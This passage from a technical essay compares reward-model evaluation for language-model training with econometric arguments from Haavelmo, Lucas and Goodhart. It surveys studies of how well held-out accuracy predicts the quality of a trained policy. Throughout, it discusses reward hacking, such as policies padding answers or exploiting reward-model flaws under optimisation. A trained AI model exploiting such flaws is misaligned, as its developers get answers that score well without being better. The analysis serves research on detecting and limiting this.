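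Suppose, for example, that buyers purchase 100 − 2b units when they pay a price b, and producers supply 3s units when they receive a price s. Without a tax the two prices are equal, so the market settles at a price of 20 and sales of 60. Over the years, buyers' incomes rise and fall, which shifts demand, while supply conditions stay the same. Every observed pair of price and quantity therefore lies on the supply curve, and an economist who studies the record finds that sales are always three times the price. This relation predicts perfectly as long as only incomes disturb the market.

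The government then imposes a 10% tax, so buyers pay 1.1 times what producers receive. If s is the price producers receive, solving 100 − 2.2s = 3s gives s of about 19.2. Buyers pay about 21.2, and sales are about 57.7. An economist who put the new price buyers pay into the old relation would have predicted that sales would rise to about 63.5.

To get the right answer, the economist has to know how buyers respond to price, and can't learn that from the record of changing incomes. That requires data from years when something else moved the price, such as a bad harvest. The developer with the word-counting model has the same problem. Length and content always rise together in the starting policy's answers, so collecting more of them won't help the developer learn what readers think of length alone.

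As Heckman stresses, the economist must not only know the structure but also connect the new policy to something that has varied before. Marschak could do this because buyers should respond to a price rise caused by a tax as they respond to any other price rise. He also assumed that the supply and demand curves were straight lines, so a few observations were enough to determine them at every price. Without that assumption, past prices would have to cover the range that the tax will bring about. If a tax changed at random in an economy where there had never been such uncertainty, economists would have no past data from which to predict its effects.

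A developer who had somehow learned the values 3 and −0.02 from answers of up to 300 words would also have to ask whether they hold for longer answers. Using them to predict the response to a 900-word answer means assuming that readers find the last word as tiresome as the first. Readers might find the later words much more tiresome, or they might stop reading.

Marschak found that many decisions require knowing only part of the structure. For example, to work out how an externally imposed price change affects consumers' welfare, an economist needs the demand curve but can ignore supply. Similarly, a developer doesn't have to reconstruct how people read and judge an answer. If training will mainly make answers longer, the developer needs to model correctly how padding affects people's judgement.

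How much structure is necessary depends on how the developer uses the scores. Looking things up is enough for grading the starting policy's own answers, so the word-counting model will do. Light best-of-n sampling is nearly as safe. If one in every 1,000 of the starting policy's answers is padded, and these answers are longer than all the others, best-of-4 sampling will return a padded answer about 0.4% of the time. With the same policy, raters and reward model, best-of-1,000 sampling will return one 63% of the time.

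### Friedman's footnote

Friedman discussed the Cowles group's work in the eleventh footnote of his essay, citing Haavelmo's 1944 study and two papers by Marschak, among others. The group divided the choice of a hypothesis into two steps. A researcher first selected a class of admissible hypotheses, called a "model", and then used the data to select one member of it, called a "structure". Friedman allowed that this division might be useful in some kinds of work, but as a matter of method he called it "an entirely arbitrary subdivision", no better than any other that suited an investigator's convenience. He also worried that researchers would unknowingly apply different criteria at the two steps, although both involved the same kind of choice.

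In the footnote, Friedman was objecting to a way of organising research. He was not rejecting structural relations in the sense of relations that survive a change of policy, which he did not discuss. He used "structure" to mean one hypothesis picked from a class.

Even so, Friedman passed over the most useful part of what Haavelmo wrote. In the example of the longer answers, a rule that counts words and a rule that weighs points against words fit the starting policy's answers equally well. Friedman's tie-breaker, simplicity, is partly arbitrary and favours counting words. Haavelmo gave a reason for choosing between the two rules that isn't arbitrary, which is that only one will still hold after the change the developer is about to make.

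### When people respond to the policy

By the 1960s, many economists believed that governments could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, because the two had moved in opposite directions in the past, a relation known as the Phillips curve. Friedman argued against this in his presidential address to the American Economic Association, published in 1968, saying that the relation would shift once a government tried to exploit it. Unexpected inflation can raise employment for a while, but when people come to expect it, they build it into wages and prices, and unemployment returns to where it was. Edmund Phelps reached the same conclusion independently.

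Writing in 1975 about attempts to control the money supply, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed more generally that any statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities put pressure on it for purposes of control. Most people now quote Goodhart's law in a later and broader paraphrase, that when a measure becomes a target it ceases to be a good measure. Researchers have since distinguished several ways this can happen. Goodhart's own version was about a relation between two things, such as money and incomes, that a central bank had observed without interfering and then tried to use to control one through the other.

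The economist Robert Lucas gave the best-known statement of the problem in 1976. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, he criticised the large statistical models that governments were using to compare policies. He praised the models' short-term forecasts and expected them to improve, but he argued that whatever made those forecasts successful had no bearing on whether the models could predict the effects of a new policy. One of his examples is the Phillips curve, which he analysed using output instead of unemployment.

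In his example, many suppliers sell in separate markets, and each can see only the price in its own. When that price is higher than expected, there are two possible reasons. Demand for the supplier's own goods may have risen, which makes it worth producing more, or all prices may have risen, which doesn't. The supplier can't tell these apart and so attributes part of the surprise to each. The share attributed to the supplier's own market is

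θ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ² measures how much prices vary between markets and σ² how much the general price level varies around what people expected. Averaged over all the markets, the local differences cancel out. If the general price level drifts upwards at a steady average rate, with unpredictable shocks around it, what remains is

output above trend = θβ × (actual inflation − average inflation)

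where β is how strongly suppliers respond when they think their own price has really risen.

If θ is 0.5, β is 1 and average inflation is 2%, output is 1% above trend in years with 4% inflation and 1% below trend in years with no inflation. An economist who plots the two finds a straight line, with output's deviation from trend equal to one percentage point less than half the inflation rate. The line would also fit any years the economist had held out. Lucas points out that adding past inflation rates to the equation would not improve it, so the economist has no statistical hint that expectations are missing.

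The government sees the line and raises average inflation to 6%, expecting output to stay 2% above trend. Suppliers come to expect 6%, and output averages its trend level. The line has shifted, and output above trend now equals half of inflation, minus 3. If the new policy also makes prices harder to predict, raising σ² from τ² to 3τ², θ falls to 0.25 and the slope of the line halves as well.

The economist's original line described the economy correctly under the old policy, and more data from the same period would only have made the estimate more precise. The argument is damaging to held-out tests because they are good at detecting a relation that holds only by chance in the training data but cannot detect one that holds only under the present policy.

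The resulting errors can be large. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how much an American tax credit would encourage firms to invest, treating every change in the credit as permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to disappear next year has a strong reason to invest now. Lucas considered a credit that was usually off for five years and then on for one. He calculated that switching it on would raise the amount of capital firms wanted by about 4.5 times as much as the Hall-Jorgenson method implied, or probably somewhat less with realistic delays.

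Lucas showed that an economic relation with an excellent record can fail under a new policy, but not that most do. Heckman thinks the supply shocks of the 1970s certainly shifted the relations that economists had estimated, but he calls the evidence that policy changes do so mixed at best. He adds that economists who tried to estimate structural relations have found few that stay stable, so a developer can't assume that a more "structural" reward model would be easy to build.

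These disappointments help explain why some still defend prediction for its own sake. Pereira (2025), in *Predictive economics*, draws on Friedman to argue that accuracy on new data is a legitimate goal for economists, not just a step towards explanation. The case is strongest when a decision needs only a forecast, such as whether a defendant is likely to reoffend if released before trial. But Pereira grants that Lucas's critique applies, and that models without structural relations may fail when policy changes, especially if people adapt strategically. Using a reward model to flag weak answers for human review also needs only a forecast. Training a policy against the reward model is a change of policy in Lucas's sense, though it doesn't require anyone to adapt.

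### The raters may not change at all

In Lucas's examples, the relation fails because people learn about the new policy and behave differently. The relation a reward model learns can fail even if raters don't change. In the example of the longer answers, readers value a point at 3 and a word at −0.02 both before and after training. They would have disliked the 900-word answer before training too, but nobody had shown them one. Haavelmo's car is therefore a better analogy than Lucas's economy, because the throttle relation can fail without any change in the driver.

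If raters stay the same, the old comparisons remain correct but incomplete, and the developer can fill the gap by asking the same people about new kinds of answer. In this respect the developer is better off than an economist who wants to know how firms will behave under an unfamiliar tax policy, since the economist can't find out by collecting more data from the years before the policy.

In Lucas's example about household spending, the standard forecast could be too high or too low, depending on the details. Training against a reward model favours overestimates. An answer can get a high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and the training algorithm makes both sorts of answer more probable because it has no information to separate them. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that a policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit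 the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving. A finance minister who uses a model to pick the best-looking of three policies runs a little of the same risk. The risk is greater in training, which selects among more possible answers than anyone could list.

Haavelmo's example suggests why the KL penalty can limit this drift. The speed tests remain a good guide while the rest of the car stays as it was, and the penalty similarly keeps the policy close to its starting point. A policy that stays close will go on writing roughly one useful point per 50 words, and while it does, word count remains a fair guide to what readers want. Held-out accuracy is therefore better evidence for a run with a strong penalty than for one with a weak penalty. In exchange, the developer gives up some of the improvement that training could have brought.

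Raters and users may also change as they get used to what a chatbot writes. Researchers use the term "performative prediction" for cases where using a prediction changes the thing predicted. If raters and users change in this way, the developer has Lucas's problem as well as Haavelmo's.

### Does Friedman's rule survive?

A defender of Friedman can say that none of this counts against his rule. Friedman asks economists for correct predictions about the consequences of "any change in circumstances", and he says that every policy conclusion depends on a prediction about doing one thing instead of another. Training a policy is a change in circumstances. The word-counting model implies that people will like a 900-word answer three times as much as a 300-word one, and they don't, so by Friedman's rule the developer should reject the model. On this view, the developer erred by testing one set of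 predictions and relying on another.

That seems right as a reading of the essay, but it doesn't help a developer who has to decide now whether to train. The 900-word answers will exist only if the developer goes ahead with the training. Until then, the word-counting model and a better one have identical records, and neither has been through the tests that would give Friedman confidence in it.

Friedman's 1968 argument shows how someone can make a good prediction in that situation. Without waiting for a government to try permanent inflation and fail, he reasoned that workers care about what their wages will buy and would eventually notice rising prices. His 1953 essay allows this kind of reasoning, since it says a hypothesis can be supported by a more general theory that has succeeded elsewhere, as the theory of plant growth supports a prediction about leaves. But a reward model is a large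 set of fitted weights and isn't part of any general theory of what people want, so its developer has no comparable source of support. Haavelmo thought that finding autonomous relations took actual knowledge of the thing in question as well as logic.

Developers can check these predictions before they release a policy to the public. They can train a policy, show its answers to raters and then discard it, which takes some computing and some of the raters' time. The claim that nobody can check the predictions before using the reward model is therefore too strong, because it treats training a policy and releasing it as the same kind of use. Governments can't try out ten years of inflation and then undo it, and Friedman accepted that economists must mostly rely on whatever "experiments" happen to occur, though he did not think this set them fundamentally apart from physicists. Developers are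 better placed than the economists he was writing for because they can run the experiment that matters to them.

They can also check some predictions before any training. Suppose the developer takes 300-word answers that make all six useful points, has someone pad them to 600 words without adding substance, and asks raters to choose between the two versions. In the example, raters value the original at 12 and the padded copy at 6, while the reward model scores them at 12 and 24. Its accuracy is 0% on these pairs, compared with 100% on a random split of the original data. Padding changes an answer's length but not its useful points, much as a bad harvest lets an economist observe a change in one factor while another stays fixed.

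This test is weak because someone has to think of padding first. Training can reveal faults that nobody anticipated, and passing a test for padding is no evidence about those. Friedman's rule therefore gives the developer a sound definition of success but very little help in finding evidence before training, because that requires guessing correctly what training will change. The guess is easiest for a short run with a strong KL penalty, since most of the answers will resemble ones the starting policy already writes.

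## Scoring on held-out comparisons, and how well the score predicts the trained model

Haavelmo's argument shows how a reward model can score perfectly on held-out comparisons and still train a policy toward the wrong behavior, but not how often this happens. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to measure this. They measure the accuracy of several reward models, use each to train a policy or filter its outputs, and check whether the more accurate reward models produced better policies. The reported correlations between accuracy and policy quality range from below zero to 0.87.

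### Building the test and reading the score

A held-out test consists of prompts, two or more responses to each, and a label for the best one. RewardBench, the most widely used public test, was released in 2024 with 2,985 prompts, each with one good and one bad response. It reuses prompts from existing chatbot tests, and some of its bad responses contain deliberate faults, such as a bug added to a working program. These faults may be quite different from the mistakes a policy makes during training.

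*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) does not use staged faults. Half of its test, Preference Proxy Evaluations, consists of 16,038 votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous chatbots a question and vote for the better reply. The other half consists of 2,555 prompts on subjects such as maths and programming. A single chatbot attempts each prompt 32 times, and a program checks which attempts are correct. The team dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the attempts succeeded, partly because a rare success may be a lucky guess based on nonsensical reasoning.

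RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, compares one correct response with three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. A reward model that beats each wrong response 90% of the time would get only 73% of these prompts right if the three comparisons were independent (0.9³). It would do somewhat better in practice, because a high score for the correct response helps in all three comparisons. A score of 73% on this test is therefore much better than 73% on pairs.

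About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, and the team checked for overlap with twenty common chatbot evaluations. Without that check, accuracy might predict a policy's results only because the same questions appeared in both the test and the evaluations. One group of prompts has several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well on these if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong is larger than the gaps among the right answers. Plain accuracy doesn't take the size of these gaps into account.

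The overall score is an unweighted average of the scores in six subject areas, some of them small. The area for precise instructions has only 160 prompts, so a score of 40% there has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The overall score has a margin of roughly 2 points. Nine models on the published leaderboard score between 75.3 and 77.7, so a developer has little reason to prefer one of them to another based on these scores.

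Correlations between accuracy and results need the same caution. A correlation of 1 means that results rise exactly in line with accuracy, and 0 means that the two have no linear relation. A rank correlation compares only the order of the models. Either can mislead when there are few models. If we rank six reward models at random, the rank correlation between that order and their results will be 0.37 or higher about a quarter of the time.

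### When the scores only sort existing responses

Held-out accuracy has predicted results best in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had one chatbot write 16 responses to each prompt in seven standard evaluations, then marked the responses that each of 113 reward models scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 and the average mark of its top-scored responses was 0.87, with a rough 95% interval of 0.82 to 0.91. Accuracy on factual questions best predicted overall results, and accuracy on maths predicted results in maths and programming especially well.

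This makes sense because best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues point out that no reward model can do better at best-of-n than a perfectly accurate one.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) report a much weaker result in *Personalized RewardBench*. They tested whether reward models can tell which of two good answers suits a particular user, then used the same models for best-of-16 sampling and reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between accuracy on the test and later results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. They call their test a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy, and it did predict better than two earlier tests of personal preferences. But they compared only six reward models, and with so few, correlations this high would often arise by chance.

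Frick and colleagues went further than filtering and trained policies, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. DPO relies on a property of the usual training objective, whose ideal policy gives each response its old probability times e^(r/β), up to a constant. Solving for the score gives

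r(x, y) = β · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + a constant that depends only on the prompt

The constant cancels when we subtract the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss without any reward model in it:

loss = −log( 1 / (1 + e^(−β(c − d))) )

Here c is the logarithm of how many times more probable the chosen response has become since training began, and d is the same quantity for the rejected response. At the start both are zero and the loss is 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one.

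This experiment used each reward model only to choose training pairs. The team had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open chatbot from Meta, write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored all of them. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and the rejected one came from a randomly drawn rank that was the same for every reward model. The team trained nine copies of the chatbot, one on each set of pairs, and put them on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024 along with three unmodified Llama models. Visitors cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which.

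The best of the nine policies scored 1216 on the Arena's scale, against 1178 for the original chatbot, which means it would win about 55% of the votes between the two. Four policies scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error, so nearly half of these well-regarded reward models brought no measurable benefit. The lowest-scoring policy was trained with by far the largest reward model, which had 340 billion parameters.

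Accuracy on the human votes predicted these results better than any other measure the team tried, with a correlation of up to 0.77. How well each reward model ranked 20 well-known chatbots overall had almost no correlation with the results. A reward model can rank the chatbots correctly by averaging over thousands of replies even if it scores many of them wrongly, but DPO depends on the individual scores.

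The 0.77 correlation deserves some caution because it comes from only nine reward models, with a rough 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.95, and is the highest of many correlations computed on the same nine. Visitors to the same website also supplied both the test votes and the final votes, so the test matched the outcome unusually closely. Accuracy at recognising correct answers predicted the final votes less well. One reward model picked the working program in only 44% of programming pairs, worse than chance, but the policy trained with it still came third with the voters.

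Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the trained models' results. The team had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, so the remaining differences in score were small and may have been mostly noise. Developers may also have tuned their reward models to a widely used test. Malik and colleagues found some sign of this, since scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for those the team had trained itself.

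### When training changes the responses

In best-of-n and in this form of DPO, the reward model scores only responses that the starting policy wrote, whereas in reinforcement learning it scores new responses as training changes the policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) tested how much difference this makes by using the same reward models for best-of-n and for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

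They built ten reward models from one chatbot, swapping the labels on a different share of the training pairs for each. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured what share of the possible gain in true reward a policy achieved when optimised on the proxy. If optimising the true reward directly would gain 4 points and optimising the proxy gained 3, the result was 0.75.

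The rank correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, which was run without a KL penalty. Under PPO, the policy trained with the most accurate proxy ranked among its rivals, on average, about as well as if it had finished second every time. Picking the most accurate reward model was a reasonable choice, but reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. Real reward models may be harder to predict than these, because random swaps cause scattered mistakes, while crowdworkers make shared ones, such as favoring dead links.

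Malik and colleagues saw a sharper contrast when they ran PPO with 17 reward models, always starting from the same policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine evaluations. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 raised that average to about the same level, close to the 60.3 that DPO had reached with the same preference data. The team reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which probably makes the results look more alike than they would to a developer who can do only one run and might stop it at the wrong time.

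The policies did much worse when the reward model and the policy were trained from different models. The team's starting policy was Tulu 3, and some of the reward models were trained from Llama 3.1 Instruct. Both come from the same base model and differ only in their later training, but that difference was enough to make some of the reward models that scored highest on the test of little help. Results also dropped when a reward model was trained on prompts unlike those in the PPO run. The team advises applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own policy instead of downloading the finished reward model.

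Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that a more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy. They trained small language models to write relevant, factual and complete answers, using reward models from different stages of training. For relevance, the reward models' accuracies ranged from 49% to 69%. Reward models of middling accuracy produced the best policies, and the team attributes this to the most accurate ones causing the policy to overfit.

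The weak point is the grading of the policies. The judge for relevance was a reward model with an accuracy of 69.6%, barely above the best one under test, and the judges for factuality and completeness had equally small leads. With such a judge, a policy could score lower for being right. Reward models from different stages of training also differ in how widely their scores vary, so accuracy may not have caused the result.

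*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner example of nearly equal accuracy with unequal results. It compared two AI judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which are language models that write out their reasons before naming the better response. Their accuracy was within a point on three tests, including 74.1% and 74.7% on one and 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2. The team used each judge to train a copy of the same policy. The proxy reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside evaluations while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

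To find out why, Lai and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro, a Google model, write a reference explanation for each test pair and check the judges' reasons against it. For instance, a judge might correctly prefer a comforting reply to a cold one but cite the comforting reply's bulleted list as the reason. On one of the tests, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that did not match the reference, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. This is a plausible explanation of the collapse, though it rests on two judges and one model's reference explanations. Gemini-3-Pro had the lowest mismatch rate of the judges in the study, as expected, since it wrote the reference explanations and did the checking.

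*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, describes a milder case. A reward model's RewardBench score gave some indication of its quality, but a higher score did not necessarily lead to a better policy on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended chat. The reward model's size was a better indicator. Training against a reward model with 7 billion parameters raised the proxy reward largely by making the answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

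*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared five ways of fitting reward models for simulated robots and mazes, rather than for language models. The reward models differed in how much probability they gave to held-out choices, a measure that takes confidence into account, but the policies trained with them performed about equally well. Those policies learned only from recordings of past behaviour, so they had little chance to reach situations that the reward models had misjudged.

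### Reward variance

Razin and colleagues worked out mathematically why a correct ranking isn't enough for reinforcement learning. Take the simplest kind of policy, which stores one adjustable number for each possible response and turns these numbers into probabilities. Ignoring the KL penalty, training changes the number for response y at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − the policy's average score)

So a response becomes more probable only if it scores above the policy's average, and its probability rises quickly only if the policy already generates it fairly often.

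Suppose a policy nearly always writes one of two responses, each about half the time. A reward model that scores them 0.2 and 0.8 pushes the policy towards the better one 60 times as hard as a reward model that scores them 0.50 and 0.51, though both rank them correctly. Multiplying the second model's scores by a constant would fix this if there were no other responses. But that model may also give −1 to gibberish and 1 to a brilliant answer, neither of which the policy ever writes. Its scores then already fill the whole scale, leaving no room to multiply them, and the policy learns almost nothing about which of its two usual responses is better, even though the reward model ranks every response perfectly.

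Reward variance measures this separation. For a given prompt, it is the average squared difference between the scores of the policy's responses and their mean. In the example it is 0.09 for the well-separated scores and 0.000025 for the others. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given gain in reward is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this lower bound tenfold.

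They prove that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which a given gain in true reward takes arbitrarily long. They also prove that there is one that ranks nearly every pair wrongly but produces the same gain quickly, because it scores one good response far above everything else. The proof assumes the simple kind of policy described above, in which learning about one response has no direct effect on similar ones. It also assumes exact calculations, while real training uses samples.

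To test the effect in practice, the team trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model as a stand-in for true reward. They made a perfectly accurate proxy by shrinking the gaps between the stand-in's scores without changing their order. As the theorem predicts, true reward rose much more slowly with this proxy than with ordinary reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the ordinary reward models worked better than training on the stand-in itself.

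After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative figure is partly due to the perfectly accurate proxy, a reward model that nobody would build on purpose. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

Variance alone is also a poor predictor of how much true reward rises. In another experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but not in true reward. The best of the four also differed between policies, because variance depends on which responses a policy tends to produce. A public leaderboard gives every developer the same ranking, so it can't reflect these differences.

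Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, used the same kind of analysis to sort a reward model's mistakes by how much damage they do. Suppose a policy writes an excellent response, worth 1, once in 1,000 attempts and a mediocre one, worth 0.8, once in ten, while everything else is worth −1. With perfectly correct scores, the formula above pushes the mediocre response up about 90 times as fast as the excellent one. The policy soon writes little else and can stay stuck there for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 prevents this, so the mistake speeds up learning.

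Other scoring mistakes have little effect on the trained model. If a bad response scores below the policy's average, its exact score hardly matters. A wrong score for a response that the policy almost never writes is also harmless at first, but the proof of this requires exponentially stricter conditions as training goes on. A long run can therefore reach the rare padded answers that a short run would miss.

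From this analysis, Shang and colleagues derived a "harm-aware" accuracy, which does not count a wrong ranking as an error if all the worse responses score below the policy's average. They tested it by training four small policies with 13 reward models each, again using a strong reward model in place of true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but no version of accuracy had a rank correlation above 0.4 with the gains, and some correlations were negative.

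### Choosing prompts and responses for the test

The developer can choose test prompts that match the intended use. In the best-of-n experiments of Wen and colleagues, accuracy on maths prompts correlated at 0.61 with results in maths, while accuracy on programming prompts correlated at only 0.24 with those same results. Matching the subject did not help in the same way under PPO, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt affects answers to the others. But accuracy predicted PPO results steadily less well as a language model reworded a larger share of the test prompts.

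It is less clear whether the test responses should come from the policy that the developer plans to train. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit. Using the policy's own responses lowered the correlation for best-of-n from 0.75 to 0.64 and raised it for PPO from 0.61 to 0.65. Razin and colleagues, however, found that the source of the responses mattered a great deal. One of their reward models was right on 76% of pairs written by other language models but only 59% of pairs from the policy itself. Reward models with this pattern of accuracy were poor training targets and tended to cause overoptimisation.

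The difference probably comes from the reward models. Wen and colleagues trained all of theirs on the same responses with different amounts of label noise, so a reward model that was bad at judging other models' responses was also bad at judging the policy's. Razin and colleagues varied which responses they trained theirs on. Public reward models also differ in the responses they were trained on, so a developer choosing among them should include the policy's own responses in the test.

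The quality of the responses also matters. For best-of-n, Wen and colleagues got the highest correlations from pairs of a middling and a poor response. For PPO, pairs of a very good and a middling response were the most informative, presumably because PPO pushes the policy further towards high-scoring responses. A test for reinforcement learning should therefore include many close comparisons between good answers, where reward models tend to do worst.

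Using five responses per prompt instead of two slightly raised the correlation between accuracy and the results of PPO, from 0.64 to 0.67. But ranking five responses takes more human comparisons than ranking two, and for a fixed number of comparisons the extra responses brought no significant benefit under PPO.

A reward model's average score can hide a weak category of prompts. When Frick and colleagues judged each reward model by its weakest category instead of its average, the correlation with the human votes rose from 0.77 to 0.80. That increase means little with nine reward models, but the correlation also rose for nearly every measure they tried. Their explanation is that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training.

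Wen and colleagues found that calibration, which measures whether the gap between two responses' scores matches how often raters prefer the higher-scored one, barely predicted results, with a correlation of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) reports that well-calibrated reward models on RewardBench 2 also tend to be accurate, though ranking models by calibration gives a different order than ranking them by accuracy. Calibration is still worth checking for a developer who needs the probabilities themselves, but it isn't a way to choose a training target.

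### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Use of the scores | Reward models | Measure of success | Relation to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 113 | Seven evaluations | 0.87 |
| Frick and colleagues | DPO | 9 | Human votes | Up to 0.77 |
| Wen and colleagues | Best-of-n | 10 | Another reward model | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | PPO | 10 | Another reward model | 0.61 |
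| Malik and colleagues | PPO | 17 | Nine evaluations | Flat for scores from 49.8 to 68.5 |
| Shang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 13 | Another reward model | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

The training method explains part of the pattern. Accuracy predicts results better when the reward model only sorts responses that the starting policy wrote than when training produces new ones. Wen and colleagues provide the best evidence for this, because they used the same ten reward models for both methods.

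The range of reward models matters too. Suppose accuracy and results have a correlation r across many reward models, and a developer considers only a group whose accuracies are spread u times as widely. If the relation is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation within that group is

r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If r = 0.87 across the full set, the correlation falls to 0.40 among models with a quarter of the original spread. Accuracy could therefore be an excellent predictor across 113 reward models, some of them bad, but a weak one among the five that a developer is seriously considering. A narrow range can't explain every weak correlation, though, since Shang and colleagues found weak correlations even after deliberately choosing reward models with widely different scores.

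The choice of test data can reverse the correlation. For the same nine reward models in the DPO experiment, the trained models' results had a correlation of 0.77 with accuracy on human votes but a negative correlation with RewardBench scores. A claim that accuracy does or doesn't predict results is therefore incomplete without the name of the test.

The length of training probably matters as well, with longer training favouring more accurate reward models. Razin and colleagues measured the gain after one pass through the data, when a reward model with widely spread scores has an advantage because the policy learns faster from it. They also found that with an imperfect proxy, true reward levels off sooner and may then fall. More accurate reward models are usually less prone to this, and in the experiments they typically reached a given true reward with less KL divergence.

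None of this justifies preferring an inaccurate reward model. The theorem about perfect accuracy applies equally to low accuracy, since at almost any level some reward models work well for training and others work badly. The one experiment that seemed to favour moderate accuracy used judges hardly better than the reward models they were judging. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good accuracy score is necessary but not sufficient for successful reinforcement learning, which fits most of the evidence. A developer with three candidates that score 55%, 71% and 72% on suitable pairs can usually drop the first, but still has almost no evidence about which of the other two to train against.

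## Estimating how much selection magnifies the model's errors

Two reward models with the same accuracy can train very different policies because accuracy weights every test pair equally, while optimisation makes overrated outputs more common. A developer can work out in advance how much more common they could become.

### A ceiling on rare faults

Suppose 1% of a policy's answers contain an invented web link. Best-of-16 sampling can return such an answer only if at least one of the 16 samples contains an invented link, and the chance of that is at most 16 × 1% = 16%. This limit holds even if the reward model always gives such answers its top score. In general, best-of-n sampling can make any kind of output at most n times as common as it is in the policy's own answers.

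The exact probabilities that Beirami and colleagues derived give the same limit. If a share F of the starting policy's outputs score no higher than a given output, and a share F⁻ score strictly lower, best-of-n returns that output with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ. A single random sample returns it with probability F − F⁻. The ratio of the first probability to the second never exceeds n, and it comes close to n only for outputs near the top of the ranking.

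The average size of the reward model's errors can therefore grow at most n-fold too. There is a more useful bound, which also covers policies trained by reinforcement learning. Let w be the number of times more probable an output is under the new policy than under the old one. The average error under the new policy equals the average of w × |error| under the old policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares, so

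average |error| under the new policy ≤ √( (1 + χ²) × old mean squared error )

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of w² under the old policy, minus 1. KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of w over the new policy's outputs, while 1 + χ² is the average of w over the same outputs, so χ² grows much faster than KL divergence when a very rare output becomes common.

For best-of-n, w is n·u^(n−1), where u is the share of outputs that score lower, and 1 + χ² is n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. If the root-mean-square error is 0.5 on the starting policy's outputs, the average error on the selected outputs is at most 0.8 at n = 4, 1.4 at n = 16 and 3.5 at n = 100.

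Choosing among the starting policy's outputs more cleverly does not remove this factor. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) compared selection methods with a target policy whose value of 1 + χ² is C. They proved that for any method, and any achievable C of at least 16, there are cases where the method's true reward falls short of the target's by at least ¼√(C × mean squared error). With C = 100 and a mean squared error of 0.04, the shortfall is at least 0.5. These are worst cases, and a particular reward model may do much better.

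### A 75% model that beats a 98% model

An invented example shows how poorly accuracy can predict the outcome. Suppose that 99% of a policy's outputs are ordinary, with true rewards normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 1% are faulty and have a true reward of −3, which is worse than nearly all the ordinary outputs.

Model A's score is the true reward plus independent normal noise, also with a standard deviation of 1. Model B scores every ordinary output at its true reward but gives every faulty output a score of 5, which puts the faulty outputs at the top.

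Model A's accuracy is 75%. To see why, take two ordinary outputs and plot the difference in their true rewards against the difference in their noise. Both differences are normal with the same spread, so the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. Model A ranks the pair wrongly only if the noise difference has the opposite sign and is larger. That happens in two wedges of 45° each, which make up a quarter of the circle. The general formula is

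accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

where ρ is the correlation between score and true reward, here 1/√2 or 0.71.

Model B makes mistakes only when exactly one output in a pair is faulty, which happens in 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 of pairs, so its accuracy is about 98%. This table gives the average true reward of the output that best-of-n returns:

| n | Perfect model | Model A | Model B | Share of Model B's choices that are faulty |
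|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 4% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.06 | 15% |
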